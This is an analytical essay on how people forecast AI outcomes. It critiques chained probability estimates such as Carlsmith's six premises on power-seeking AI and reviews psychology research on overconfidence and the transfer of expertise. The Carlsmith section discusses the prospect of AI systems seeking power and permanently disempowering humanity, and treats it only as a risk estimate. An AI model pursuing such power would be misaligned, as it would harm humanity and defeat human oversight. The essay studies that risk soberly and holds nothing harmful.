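Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, thinks that multiplying the probabilities of a list of steps usually misleads people. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 75%.

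Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, which sets out Yudkowsky's argument, allows that a low estimate of Trump's chances may have been reasonable in 2015. The mistake was more likely in giving the late stages 50% each. Those estimates should have assumed that Trump had already beaten everyone four times, and it is hard to imagine that vividly enough to change one's mind as much as seeing it happen would.

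Using the first-stage probability for every stage can cause a large error. For example, a forecaster might think a candidate who must pass six stages has a 10% chance of being strong and a 90% chance of being weak. A strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a weak one has a 40% chance. The chance of passing the first stage is therefore 45%, and using 45% for all six stages gives a 0.8% chance of passing them all. The correct figure is 5.7%, about seven times as high, because a candidate who keeps winning is probably strong. After four wins, the chance of passing both remaining stages is 64%, while squaring 45% gives 20%.

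Multiplying the probabilities of stages can give too low an estimate for other reasons. A listed stage may turn out to be unnecessary, as when Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. People also shy away from extreme probabilities, and a forecaster who never goes above 90% for any stage will give a ten-step story at most about 35% and a twenty-step story at most about 12%, even if the story is nearly certain. A motivated sceptic can also always lower the estimate by adding another stage.

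Yudkowsky first called this the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", after the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. A long list of stages may be especially persuasive to readers who know about that fallacy or about overconfidence. Yudkowsky advises never using the method, since "even Nate Silver couldn't get away with it".

If each conditional probability in a chain is right, their product is right, so an objection to multiplying them has to be about how people choose the figures. A direct guess at the answer isn't obviously better, because it can hide how many claims have to be true. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, where listing many alternative routes to an outcome can drive its estimated probability too high. Ten routes to disaster at 10% each make a 65% chance if they are independent,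 but only 10% if either all of them happen or none do. It seems better to make both a step-by-step estimate and a direct one, and find out why they differ.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contains one of the best-known estimates of AI risk. It estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The report splits the question into six premises, each conditional on the ones before. In 2023, a group of superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave their own probabilities for the same premises.

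| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that plans and understands power becomes feasible | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
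| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, whose probabilities multiply to 42% on their figures and 21% on Carlsmith's. They were far less worried about the last three, which multiply to 0.5% on their figures and 25% on Carlsmith's. Their lower overall estimate therefore comes entirely from premises about what happens after someone can build dangerous AI, including how well people respond to early failures. A better forecast of AI capabilities would do almost nothing to settle that disagreement. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, also notes that the last premise is largely a matter of ethics, which makes it an odd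 question to defer to forecasters on.

When the superforecasters estimated the probability of the whole chain directly, they gave 1%, five times the product of their figures for the individual steps. Yudkowsky would expect this gap, but it is only weak evidence of a bias because the figures in the table are medians. Each median may come from a different person, and the product of the medians needn't equal the median of the forecasters' overall estimates.

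Carlsmith tried to guard against the multiple-stage fallacy. A shorter version of the argument has three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also give about 5%. Another version lists the ways things could go well and gives them a total probability of 95%. But these versions aren't much of a test, as Carlsmith admits, because he was trying to keep all the figures consistent and had got used to thinking in six premises. Using low figures for the premises gave about 1%, and using high figures gave about 40%. Carlsmith also calls the 5% a lower bound, since AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises holding, and suggests adding a percentage point or two.

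Reviewers disagreed by much more than that. Aschenbrenner put the risk at 0.5% and Kokotajlo at 65%. Kokotajlo's figures for the six premises multiply to only 44%. The gap between 44% and 65% could come from other routes to disaster or from the downward bias that Yudkowsky describes. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, called Carlsmith's 5% estimate "much too low".

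Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objected to the report's choice of which outcome to split into steps. The report lists what has to happen for humanity to suffer a catastrophe, but one could equally list what has to happen for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. If that takes five steps at 90% each, the chance of getting there is 59%, and the other 41% looks alarming. A consistent forecaster would reach the same estimate from either list. For real people the choice probably matters a good deal, since whichever outcome is split into steps tends to look improbable.

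In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) gives his probability that AI will destroy humanity's future as "double-digit". That estimate has no 2070 deadline, so it is not quite comparable, but it is well above 5%. Other chained estimates have moved just as much. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* works through eleven claims about AI risk. Its author had arrived at 3.38% a year earlier, so it is hard to take the precision to two decimal places seriously.

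### Transformative AI at under 1%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in a contest that Open Philanthropy ran on forecasts like these. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call AI transformative only if it can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and is already in use on a large scale. They thought this required ten things.

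Five of the claims were about technology and industry. Their estimated probabilities were 60% for finding the algorithms, 40% for finding a way for AI to learn faster than people do, 16% for running costs below $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work, 60% for cheap and capable robots, and 46% for producing enough chips and electricity. The other five were about avoiding delays. Their estimated probabilities were 70% for avoiding derailment by regulation, 70% for avoiding it by war (such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan), 90% each for avoiding delays caused by AI itself and by pandemics, and 95% for avoiding a severe depression.

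The five technical steps multiply to 1.1% and the other five to 38%, for a total of 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". They argue that the steps are generic enough to cover most routes and that the probabilities are properly conditional. For example, they raise their estimates of the risk of war and regulation because governments would be frightened if transformative AI were close, and they raise their estimate of the pace of chip construction because demand for chips would be higher.

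The defence is reasonable and answers part of Yudkowsky's complaint, but the extreme answer depends heavily on the 16%. They reached that figure by comparing AI with the human brain, and were only 80% sure that AI would need a computing rate within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, in either direction. They also thought that existing hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and would improve at most 100-fold in 15 years. Uncertainty that wide makes it hard to be very confident of anything that follows.

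AI progress since 2023 bears most directly on the first two steps, to which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a joint probability of 24%. That 24% now looks much too low, although the 27-hour time horizon that METR found for public models doesn't prove that AI can learn every human job. If both steps were certain, the paper's other estimates would multiply to 1.7%, which is above the figure in its title.

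Even if the cost step were also certain, the overall probability would be only 10%, because the steps involving robots, factories and politics would still be uncertain. We can't determine from results in mathematics or coding whether China will invade Taiwan. A reader who treats faster progress in software as proof that the economy will be automated by 2043 is applying confidence from one domain to others.

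On the other hand, the remaining figures should change. AI that does most software work would presumably help to design robots and chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept this for robots but expect physics to limit how much AI can speed up improvements in chips. If the probabilities for robots and chip production both rise to 85%, the total becomes 27%, well inside the contest judges' range of roughly 10% to 45%. Progress could also lower the probabilities for the political steps, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect, since more capable AI gives governments more reason to regulate or fight. Nothing has refuted their forecast yet, and its deadline is 17 years away, but a probability below 1% is no longer defensible.

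### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even in 2023, there was a reason to doubt such a low figure without disputing any of the ten steps. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of an event only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

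Suppose a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is only a one in a thousand chance that the report has a serious flaw, and if it does, the probability of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

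One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that the report's argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them got the scrutiny that top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. An argument can be flawed in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its calculations. Forecasts about AI are surely no less prone to error, as titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model showed.

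Suppose there is a 20% chance that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's framework is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the probability of transformative AI by 2043 is 20%, a middling figure by the judges' standards. The total probability is then 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 20%, or about 4.3%. This is more than ten times their 0.4% estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the framework is flawed.

The correction can raise or lower an estimate, but it matters mainly for extreme figures. Writer B gives government control of the AI companies a probability of 38%. If there is a 10% chance that the analysis is flawed, and the probability in that case is 30%, the total falls only to 37%. If another writer puts every link at 99%, the chain comes to 95%, and the conclusion to 96% once other routes are included. The same correction lowers that to 89%.

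Ord and colleagues explain that a second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the correction if it is independent of the first. Two essays that predict a government project from the same compute trends and the same Manhattan Project analogy would mostly share their flaws, so their agreement adds little.

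## Why does confidence spread to claims it was not earned on?

In the invented chain, Writer A gave all five claims 90% confidence, though the evidence for the last three was much thinner than for the first two. Psychologists have found several habits of mind that could lead a real writer to do the same, and another that could lead readers to accept that confidence.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people judge dots, letters and quiz questions on a screen. Those judgments take seconds, while an essay like *Situational Awareness* takes months, which leaves time for redrafting and for colleagues to object. Applying the results to strategy writing is therefore an inference, and it is safer for some of the effects than for others.

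### From one judgment to the next

In *Confidence Leak in Perceptual Decision Making*, Rahnev, Koizumi and colleagues (2015) showed volunteers 40 jumbled letters for one second. The letters were Xs and Os, coloured red or blue independently of their shape. Volunteers judged whether there were more Xs or more Os and rated their confidence from 1 to 4, then did the same for red and blue. The analysis covers 26 people, who each did this 400 times.

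People felt surer about the colours when they had just felt sure about the letters. The correlation between the two ratings averaged 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and it was positive for 25 of the 26 people. The researchers call this confidence leak. People did hardly any better on the colours after getting the letters right than after getting them wrong, so the effect wasn't just a result of their having good and bad moments.

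The best evidence of cause and effect comes from blocks where the colour question was much easier, and people got 88% right instead of 68%. They became more confident about the letters too, although the letter question was as hard as before and they did no better on it.

In a second experiment, volunteers reported their confidence in two different ways. On one question they slid a marker along a line. On the other they chose between answering and taking a guaranteed two points, with cash for the top scorers. The correlation between the two measures was 0.26. In a third experiment, the only task was to judge which way a pattern tilted, and the correlation between each confidence rating and the next was 0.28.

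Rahnev and colleagues think people treat their own confidence as a clue about conditions. Fog or a headache makes every visual task harder at once, so if one judgment felt easy, the next probably will too. In their model, a person expects the second task to be clearer than usual by a factor of

e^(θ × ΔC)

where ΔC is how far the first confidence rating was above that person's average, and θ is how strongly the person adjusts. The average θ in the first experiment was 0.27. Suppose someone whose average rating is 2.5 gives the letters a 4. They will expect the colours to be about 1.5 times as clear as usual, and will read too much into what they see. Evidence that should make them 75% sure, or odds of 3 to 1, will make them 84% sure, because 3 to the power of 1.5 is about 5.2.

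This habit is sensible when tasks get harder and easier together, but in AI strategy they mostly don't. Long data series make computing trends easy to extrapolate, but they don't make a cabinet's decisions easier to predict. If writer B made the same adjustment to the three claims about the economy, the military and politics, each would rise only modestly, from 65% to about 72%, but the probability of the whole chain would rise from 22% to 30%. We can't infer from laboratory data how large the effect would be in an essay, or whether there would be one.

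Later work confirms the effect but gives reasons to expect less of it in essays. Bocheva, Xue and Rahnev (2026), in *Serial effects in choice and confidence modulate each other*, reanalysed 26 experiments with 1,876 people and found confidence leak in every one. A rating one point higher predicted a rating on the next trial about 0.24 points higher in visual tasks, but only 0.10 points higher in memory tasks. The effect was much weaker when people changed their answer from one trial to the next than when they repeated it, at 0.13 versus 0.32 in visual tasks and roughly zero versus 0.17 in memory tasks. It had also faded considerably five trials later, and answering with the other hand weakens it too.

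Confidence also leaked between tasks in an earlier experiment that alternated memory and visual questions, so the effect can cross between quite different tasks. But it fades within a few trials, and a writer may spend weeks between a chapter on computing power and one on the US government, so it probably can't carry confidence from one to the other by itself. It seems more likely to matter when someone fills in a table of probabilities in one sitting, as people do with arguments like Carlsmith's.

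### People who are sure of everything

Some writers may be equally sure about computer chips and government cabinets because that is their usual level of confidence. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, gave 181 young adults in Grenoble four tasks with 40 questions each. The tasks were to remember pairs of words, answer general-knowledge questions, say which of two circles contained more dots, and add up the numbers in a short code while remembering its letters. After every answer, participants rated their confidence from 0% to 100%.

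People who were more confident on one task tended to be more confident on the others. Correlations between the six pairs of tasks ranged from 0.19 to 0.39, and only the weakest, between the dots and word-pairs tasks, did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance.

They also measured how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. Someone who is 90% confident when right and 40% confident when wrong separates them well, while someone who always says 70% doesn't separate them at all. This is easier on an easy task, so the researchers divided each person's result by the result expected from their accuracy. Psychologists call this ratio metacognitive efficiency, and it is closely related to discrimination in forecasting. A ratio of 1 means that people's confidence reflects all the information they used to answer.

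Metacognitive efficiency also seemed to carry over between tasks, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.69. Five of the six correlations were clearly above zero, and the exception was again the one between dots and word pairs. Other studies have found much less carry-over.

| Study | People | Tasks | Correlation in confidence level | Correlation in metacognitive efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazancieux and colleagues | 181 | Word pairs, general knowledge, dots, codes | 0.19 to 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.69 |
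| Benwell and colleagues | 473 | Dots, countries' populations | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Lee and colleagues, choosing between two items | 96 | Sizes of circles, memory for patterns | – | 0.31 |
| Lee and colleagues, with yes-or-no questions | 93 and 94 | The same | – | 0.07 and 0.09 |

Benwell, Mohr and colleagues (2022), in *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population*, had people compare numbers of dots in one task and the populations of countries in another. People's confidence on one task predicted their confidence on the other fairly well, but their skill at knowing when they were right on one barely predicted that skill on the other. Lee, Ruby and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, found that the correlation in this skill between tasks depended on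 the format of the questions. It was moderate when people chose between two items in both tasks, and it disappeared when one or both tasks asked a yes-or-no question about a single item.

Part of the disagreement is statistical. With 40 questions per task, each person's efficiency is hard to measure, and noisy measurements make correlations look weaker. Mazancieux and colleagues used a model that accounts for this noise, and simulations supported their choice. When they used a simpler method that estimates each person separately, the correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.25, and only two remained significant. Benwell and colleagues also estimated each person separately, and they warn that noise may explain some of the gap between their two figures.

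Even so, people's level of confidence seems to carry over between domains more reliably than their ability to tell when they are right. This is worse for readers of strategy essays than the reverse would be, because a writer's confident tone will tend to continue into the political chapters whether or not their good judgment does.

Ability can't fully explain why people who are confident on one task tend to be confident on another. In the study by Benwell and colleagues, accuracy on the two tasks correlated at 0.26, half the correlation for confidence. People who reported more compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts were less accurate on both tasks but more confident. People who reported more anxiety and depression were less confident on both without being less accurate, so underconfidence spreads too. West and Stanovich studied overconfidence directly in 1997 and found that people who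 overrated themselves on general-knowledge questions also tended to do so on a test of motor skill.

A correlation of 0.52 means that confidence on one task explains only about a quarter of the variation in confidence on the other, so sounding sure about benchmarks isn't enough to show that a writer is overconfident about geopolitics. But if someone gives much the same probability to every link in a long argument, temperament is one possible reason, and a reader can't rule it out without looking at the evidence for each link.

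### Feeling like an expert

People also judge whether they know a particular thing by how much they think they know about the subject. *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, a 2015 article by Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning, tested this with a list of financial terms. Most were real, but "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit" were made up. The more people thought they knew about personal finance, the more they claimed to know about the made-up terms, regardless of how much they actually knew about finance.

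People who felt more expert in a subject were more likely to claim knowledge of made-up items on a list, even when warned that some items were fictitious. In another experiment, some people took an easy geography quiz and others took a hard one. The easy quiz made people feel more expert, and those who took it were more likely to say they knew places that don't exist. This experiment matters most because it shows that feeling expert can cause false claims, not just accompany them.

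However, people who thought highly of their knowledge of biology overclaimed specifically about biology. This suggests that feeling like an expert on AI would not make someone think they understand the Chinese Politburo.

The risk probably comes from how people decide which questions belong to their field. Someone who has spent years at an AI company may see "How will governments respond to AI?" as a question in their field because it mentions AI, although most of the answer depends on governments. An economist may see "How will AI affect growth?" as an economics question, although much of the answer depends on what the models will be able to do. This is a conjecture, because the experiments used subjects such as biology and finance, which have much clearer borders than AI strategy.

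Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, found that true experts were less likely to overclaim, while people who merely saw themselves as experts were more likely to. Knowledge protected people most when they also rated their own expertise highly. An AI researcher can presumably spot an invented training method at once but may miss an implausible account of how Congress passes a budget.

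Experts can overrate themselves even inside their own field. Fisher and Keil, in *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), asked people how well they could explain various things, had them write out the explanations, and then asked again. Educated people judged themselves fairly accurately on everyday topics but started out too confident on topics from their university subject, apparently because they hadn't noticed how much detail they had forgotten. An economist who last worked through a growth model as a student might believe they can explain exactly why AI can't raise growth to 30% a year, and not realize they can't until they try to write it down.

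### When detail makes a story seem likelier

Long scenarios bring in another problem, the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken, and concerned about discrimination and social justice. They asked students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People seem to make this mistake because they judge how well a description fits instead of how often it would be true.

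Some critics reply that the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, in which case their answers make sense. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is harder to explain away, and closer to AI strategy. In 1982 they split professional forecasters at a conference into two groups. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The other estimated the probability that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none could have read one as excluding the other. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break that they hadn't thought of, and this raised their estimates more than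 the need for an additional event lowered them.

*AI 2027* has many passages of this kind. Before reading it, someone might assign a low probability to an American-Chinese arms race over AI by a certain date. After several pages in which spies steal a model and Beijing concentrates its computing power, they may assign a higher one, even though the question now includes a theft that might never happen. Some of the increase may be reasonable, because the story may have revealed a route to an arms race that the reader had overlooked. But the reader should then raise the probability of an arms race in general and keep the probability of this particular route below it.

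Events can seem too likely when a writer tells them as a story, because each one makes the next feel natural. Yudkowsky's complaint about multiplying stages describes the opposite mistake, where the same events can seem too unlikely because a sceptic lists them as hurdles and each one looks like another chance to fail.

Imagining how an outcome might come about can make even experts think it more likely. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which reported how badly many experts predict political events, the political psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking specialists about the possible futures of countries, including whether Quebec would leave Canada. When he had them imagine various outcomes in detail, they raised their probabilities for one after another, until the total for mutually exclusive outcomes was well over 100%. The flexible, eclectic thinkers who had made better forecasts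 in his main study were more affected than those who stuck to one big idea, probably because they could think of more ways for each outcome to happen.

Tetlock's experts imagined several futures, so the inflation was visible when their probabilities added up to more than 100%. Someone who imagines only one future in detail gets no such warning. This is a concern for a team that spends months on a single storyline, and for the tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027*, since players go through one sequence of events at a time. Tetlock's exercise took far less time than writing a scenario, but it is still the closest of these experiments to strategy writing because it used real experts, political questions and detailed stories.

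The *AI 2027* team didn't necessarily convince themselves of their scenario by writing it. They pushed back their median date for superhuman coders within months of publication, so working on the scenario evidently didn't stop them from revising that estimate. They gave no comparable probabilities for the espionage and the arms race, so nobody can check whether imagining those events in detail made the team think them more likely.

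### Whom readers trust

Readers have to decide how far to believe an author on subjects they can't judge themselves. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, studied a simple version of this problem. They asked American volunteers to work out which coloured shapes were "blaps". No rule determined the answer, so volunteers got only about half right. Between shapes, the volunteers said whether they agreed with political statements, such as that a lower voting age would get young people interested in politics.

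After each answer, volunteers saw an answer that they believed came from one of four earlier participants. These sources were actually computer programs that differed in politics and in skill. Volunteers then rated each source's skill with shapes on a scale from 0 to 100. In a final round of 120 shapes, they chose which of two sources to consult each time, believing that good performance would earn them a bonus.

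| Program | Agreed with the volunteer on politics | Right about shapes | Average rating of its skill | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded and skilled | 80% | 80% | 75 | 33% |
| Like-minded and guessing | 80% | 50% | 69 | 30% |
| Opposed and skilled | 20% | 80% | 63 | 24% |
| Opposed and guessing | 20% | 50% | 56 | 13% |

Political agreement raised the rating by about 12 points, while skill raised it by only about 6. Volunteers even preferred a like-minded program to a skilled one with opposing politics, although this hurt their chances of earning a bonus. They were also more influenced by advice from like-minded programs. Marks and colleagues explain this as a halo effect, where a good opinion of someone in one respect improves our opinion of them in others.

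The results held up in a second sample reported in the same paper. The comparison between politics and skill may still be somewhat unfair to the volunteers. Only 97 of the 154 people who began the study went on to the choices, because the researchers required them to identify correctly which programs shared their politics. The researchers set no such test for noticing skill. Volunteers also saw each program classify only 20 shapes, so they had to notice the difference between 16 right answers and 10 while keeping track of everything else. With a longer record, skill might well have counted for more.

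The volunteers learned immediately whether each program had been right about a shape, yet politics still distorted their view of its skill. Readers of strategy essays are worse off in one respect, because they may wait years to learn whether a forecast about Chinese espionage or the nationalisation of AI companies was right. Until then, they can judge it by little except the author's record on other subjects and their own sympathies.

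Readers can easily mistake their agreement with an author for the kind of evidence of skill that a good track record provides. A reader who has believed in rapid AI progress for years may feel that an author who shares this belief has good judgment, and then trust the author's account of what Beijing will do.

Readers' political sympathies can also affect how they judge the technical claims. Aschenbrenner called one of his chapters *The Free World Must Prevail*. A reader who shares this hope may accept his estimates of how fast algorithms improve too readily. A reader who finds it alarming may dismiss his figures for the growth of training compute, even though they come from Epoch AI and their accuracy doesn't depend on his political conclusions.

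## Does expertise in one field carry over to another?

People who trust an AI researcher on Chinese politics because the researcher was right about language models are assuming that some skill in one field carries over to the other. Psychologists call this transfer. In more than a century of research, they have found plenty of it between similar tasks and very little between dissimilar ones.

### From marking verbs to playing chess

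Schools around 1900 claimed to train pupils' general powers of attention and accuracy. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this claim in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. One volunteer practised marking the verbs in English texts for about 250 minutes. The time for a set amount of work fell from 617 seconds to 431, and the errors fell from 22 to 11. When the same person marked other parts of speech, the time fell only slightly, from 42 minutes 36 seconds before the practice to 40 minutes 55 seconds after it, and the errors rose from 15 to 50.

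Results varied a lot between people. Another volunteer practised on verbs for 90 minutes and then cut their errors on other parts of speech from 15 to 4. But eight people who took three of the tests twice, with no practice in between, got 5% to 14% faster the second time, so some of the apparent transfer was probably familiarity with the test. Thorndike and Woodworth admitted that their experiments were rough. They thought practice on one task helped with another when both shared particular elements, such as looking out for the letter "s".

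Modern studies are much larger. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled experiments that taught children chess or music, or drilled their working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and manipulate it. Researchers then tested the children on other things, such as mathematics, reading and general intelligence. The table gives the average benefit in standard deviations. A benefit of 0.34 means the average trained child would outscore about 63% of untrained children.

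| Training | All studies | Other children did nothing special | Other children did a different activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | – | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The benefits almost disappear in the last column, which is the fairest test because the excitement of a new activity can improve scores by itself. But even in the fairest comparison, working-memory training improved children's scores on other memory tests by 0.44 standard deviations, so near transfer seems to be real.

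Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, combined 14 such analyses, covering 21,968 people of all ages and adding video games to the list. The average far transfer, meaning transfer between dissimilar tasks, was 0.12. It fell to 0.00 when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and kept only studies that gave the comparison group another activity. They conclude that far-transfer effects "do not exist".

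Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, warned against summing up far transfer in a single number. They list nine ways two tasks can differ. Three concern what people transfer: the type of skill, how researchers measure the improvement, and how much people have to remember for themselves. The other six concern the context: the subject, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose, the social setting, and the form of the task, such as written or spoken. They found substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but no tests of other important conditions.

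Gobet and Sala have a good answer for brain training, because they checked whether chess, music and other programmes had different effects and found no real differences. But all these programmes tried to make people generally cleverer, and the studies didn't test whether someone who has learned to forecast benchmark scores is any better at forecasting elections. An AI researcher who starts writing about Chinese espionage makes a much bigger change than a forecaster who predicts both benchmark scores and elections on the same website, where the subject and perhaps the time span change but the purpose and form of the task stay the same.

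Success in one field can also be evidence of general ability, even if no skill transfers. Sala and Gobet found that chess players' general mental ability was half a standard deviation above that of non-players, which puts the average player at about the 69th percentile of non-players. Teaching people chess doesn't seem to make them cleverer, so clever people are probably more inclined to take it up and do well at it. Good work on AI is likewise evidence that its author is able, but the author may still know nothing about other subjects, such as the Politburo.

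### Why skill stays local

In studies published in 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed people a chess position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters could replace far more of the pieces than beginners when the position came from a real game, but their advantage almost vanished when the pieces were placed at random. Masters do better on real positions because they recognize familiar groups of pieces, not because they have extraordinary memories in general. Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 of these patterns, which take years to learn and don't help with anything except chess.

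People can apply a general principle more widely than a pattern. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) describes a 1941 experiment in which boys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Some had first learned how water bends light, which makes the target appear to be in a different place. When the experimenters changed the depth, those boys needed fewer shots than the others to hit the target again. The principle helped because the new task still involved light passing through water.

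Professional habits can also help somewhat outside a person's specialty. Ballantyne reports a 1991 study in which Samuel Wineburg gave historians and high-school students conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, the start of the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, other historians came next and the students last. The other historians knew less about the period but still asked who had written each document and why. A political scientist reading about AI, or an AI researcher reading about politics, may likewise do better than a novice and worse than a specialist.

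People sometimes apply a skill where it doesn't work. Experimenters asked middle-school students how old a ship's captain was if the ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and about three-quarters gave a number. One explained that adding is what you do in problems like this. People who have had great success forecasting AI performance by extending straight lines on graphs may be tempted to forecast public concern or government spending the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

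### When to trust an expert's intuition

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, tried to explain why one group of researchers kept finding that experts judged poorly while another found them impressive. The first group had mostly studied fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, and the second mostly fields such as physics. Shanteau argued that the tasks explained the difference. Experts tend to do well when they judge things instead of behaviour, when the problem is repetitive and fairly predictable, and when they get feedback. It also helps to be able to break the problem into parts and check it by objective analysis.

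In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) argue that intuitive expertise requires an environment regular enough to be predictable and a chance to learn its regularities. They agreed on this despite coming from rival schools. Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied how experienced people make good decisions at work. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers from both schools have agreed since the 1990s that decision-making expertise is real but develops only under certain conditions.

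The two ends of a typical AI strategy argument could hardly be more different by these standards.

| Condition | Predicting next year's benchmark scores | Predicting how a government will react to much more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A model's answers to set problems | The behaviour of people, who may change course because of the prediction |
| Repetition | New models every few months | A handful of loosely similar cases, such as the atomic bomb |
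| Feedback | Public scores, often within weeks | Years away, and officials may hide their reasons |
| Objective analysis | Trends that anyone can test on past data | Analogies and exercises that analysts interpret differently |

The contrast is less stark for other questions. Benchmark forecasters still get surprised, as they did with Cybench, and nobody gets much practice forecasting the first AI that can do a researcher's whole job. Specialists on Congress see many bills succeed or fail, so they can learn how bills usually fare, but they have never seen Congress respond to machines that outperform every human expert.

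Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill that covers some of a professional's tasks but not others. Auditors, nurses and physicians, for example, appear on both Shanteau's list of experts who perform well and his list of those who perform badly. Few professionals have had the chance to master every task in their job, and they may not notice when they move from a task they have mastered to one they haven't. An AI researcher may therefore have excellent intuitions about which training run will work but poor ones about how soon hospitals will buy the resulting model. An economist who is good at forecasting next quarter's unemployment may be no good at forecasting a technology that has never existed.

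### Calibration at work

The professions with the best-known records of good calibration get plenty of feedback. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in the 1970s that when American weather forecasters gave a certain chance of rain, it rained about that often. Gideon Keren (1987) asked bridge players for the probability that they or their opponents would make a contract, which is a promise to win a certain number of tricks. Expert players were almost perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident. Forecasters learn whether they were right within a day or so, and bridge players within minutes.

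Without that sort of practice, knowing more about a subject doesn't always improve calibration. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) asked information-technology professionals and university students for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer. Some questions were about the technology industry and others about the students' university, so each group was expert on one subject and novice on the other. On their own subject, people gave ranges centred closer to the right answer, which should have made the ranges contain it more often. But the ranges were also narrower, which offset that advantage, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

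Suppose an AI researcher is 90% sure that a model will score between 78% and 84% on a test, and an economist is 90% sure that it will score between 50% and 95%. The model scores 86%, which is outside the researcher's range but inside the economist's. The midpoint of the researcher's range was still closer, at 5 points off compared with 13.5 for the economist's. The researcher is therefore the better person to ask for a single best guess, but anyone who needs to know how badly things could go might want to widen the researcher's range first.

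McKenzie and colleagues also found that both groups wrongly expected experts to be much less overconfident than novices. A reader of strategy essays who makes the same mistake will take a well-informed author's narrow range as a sign that the author knows how uncertain to be. This is a danger even when the author stays within their own field. Outside it, the author also loses the one clear advantage the experts had, which was that their estimates were closer to the truth.

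### Trespassing

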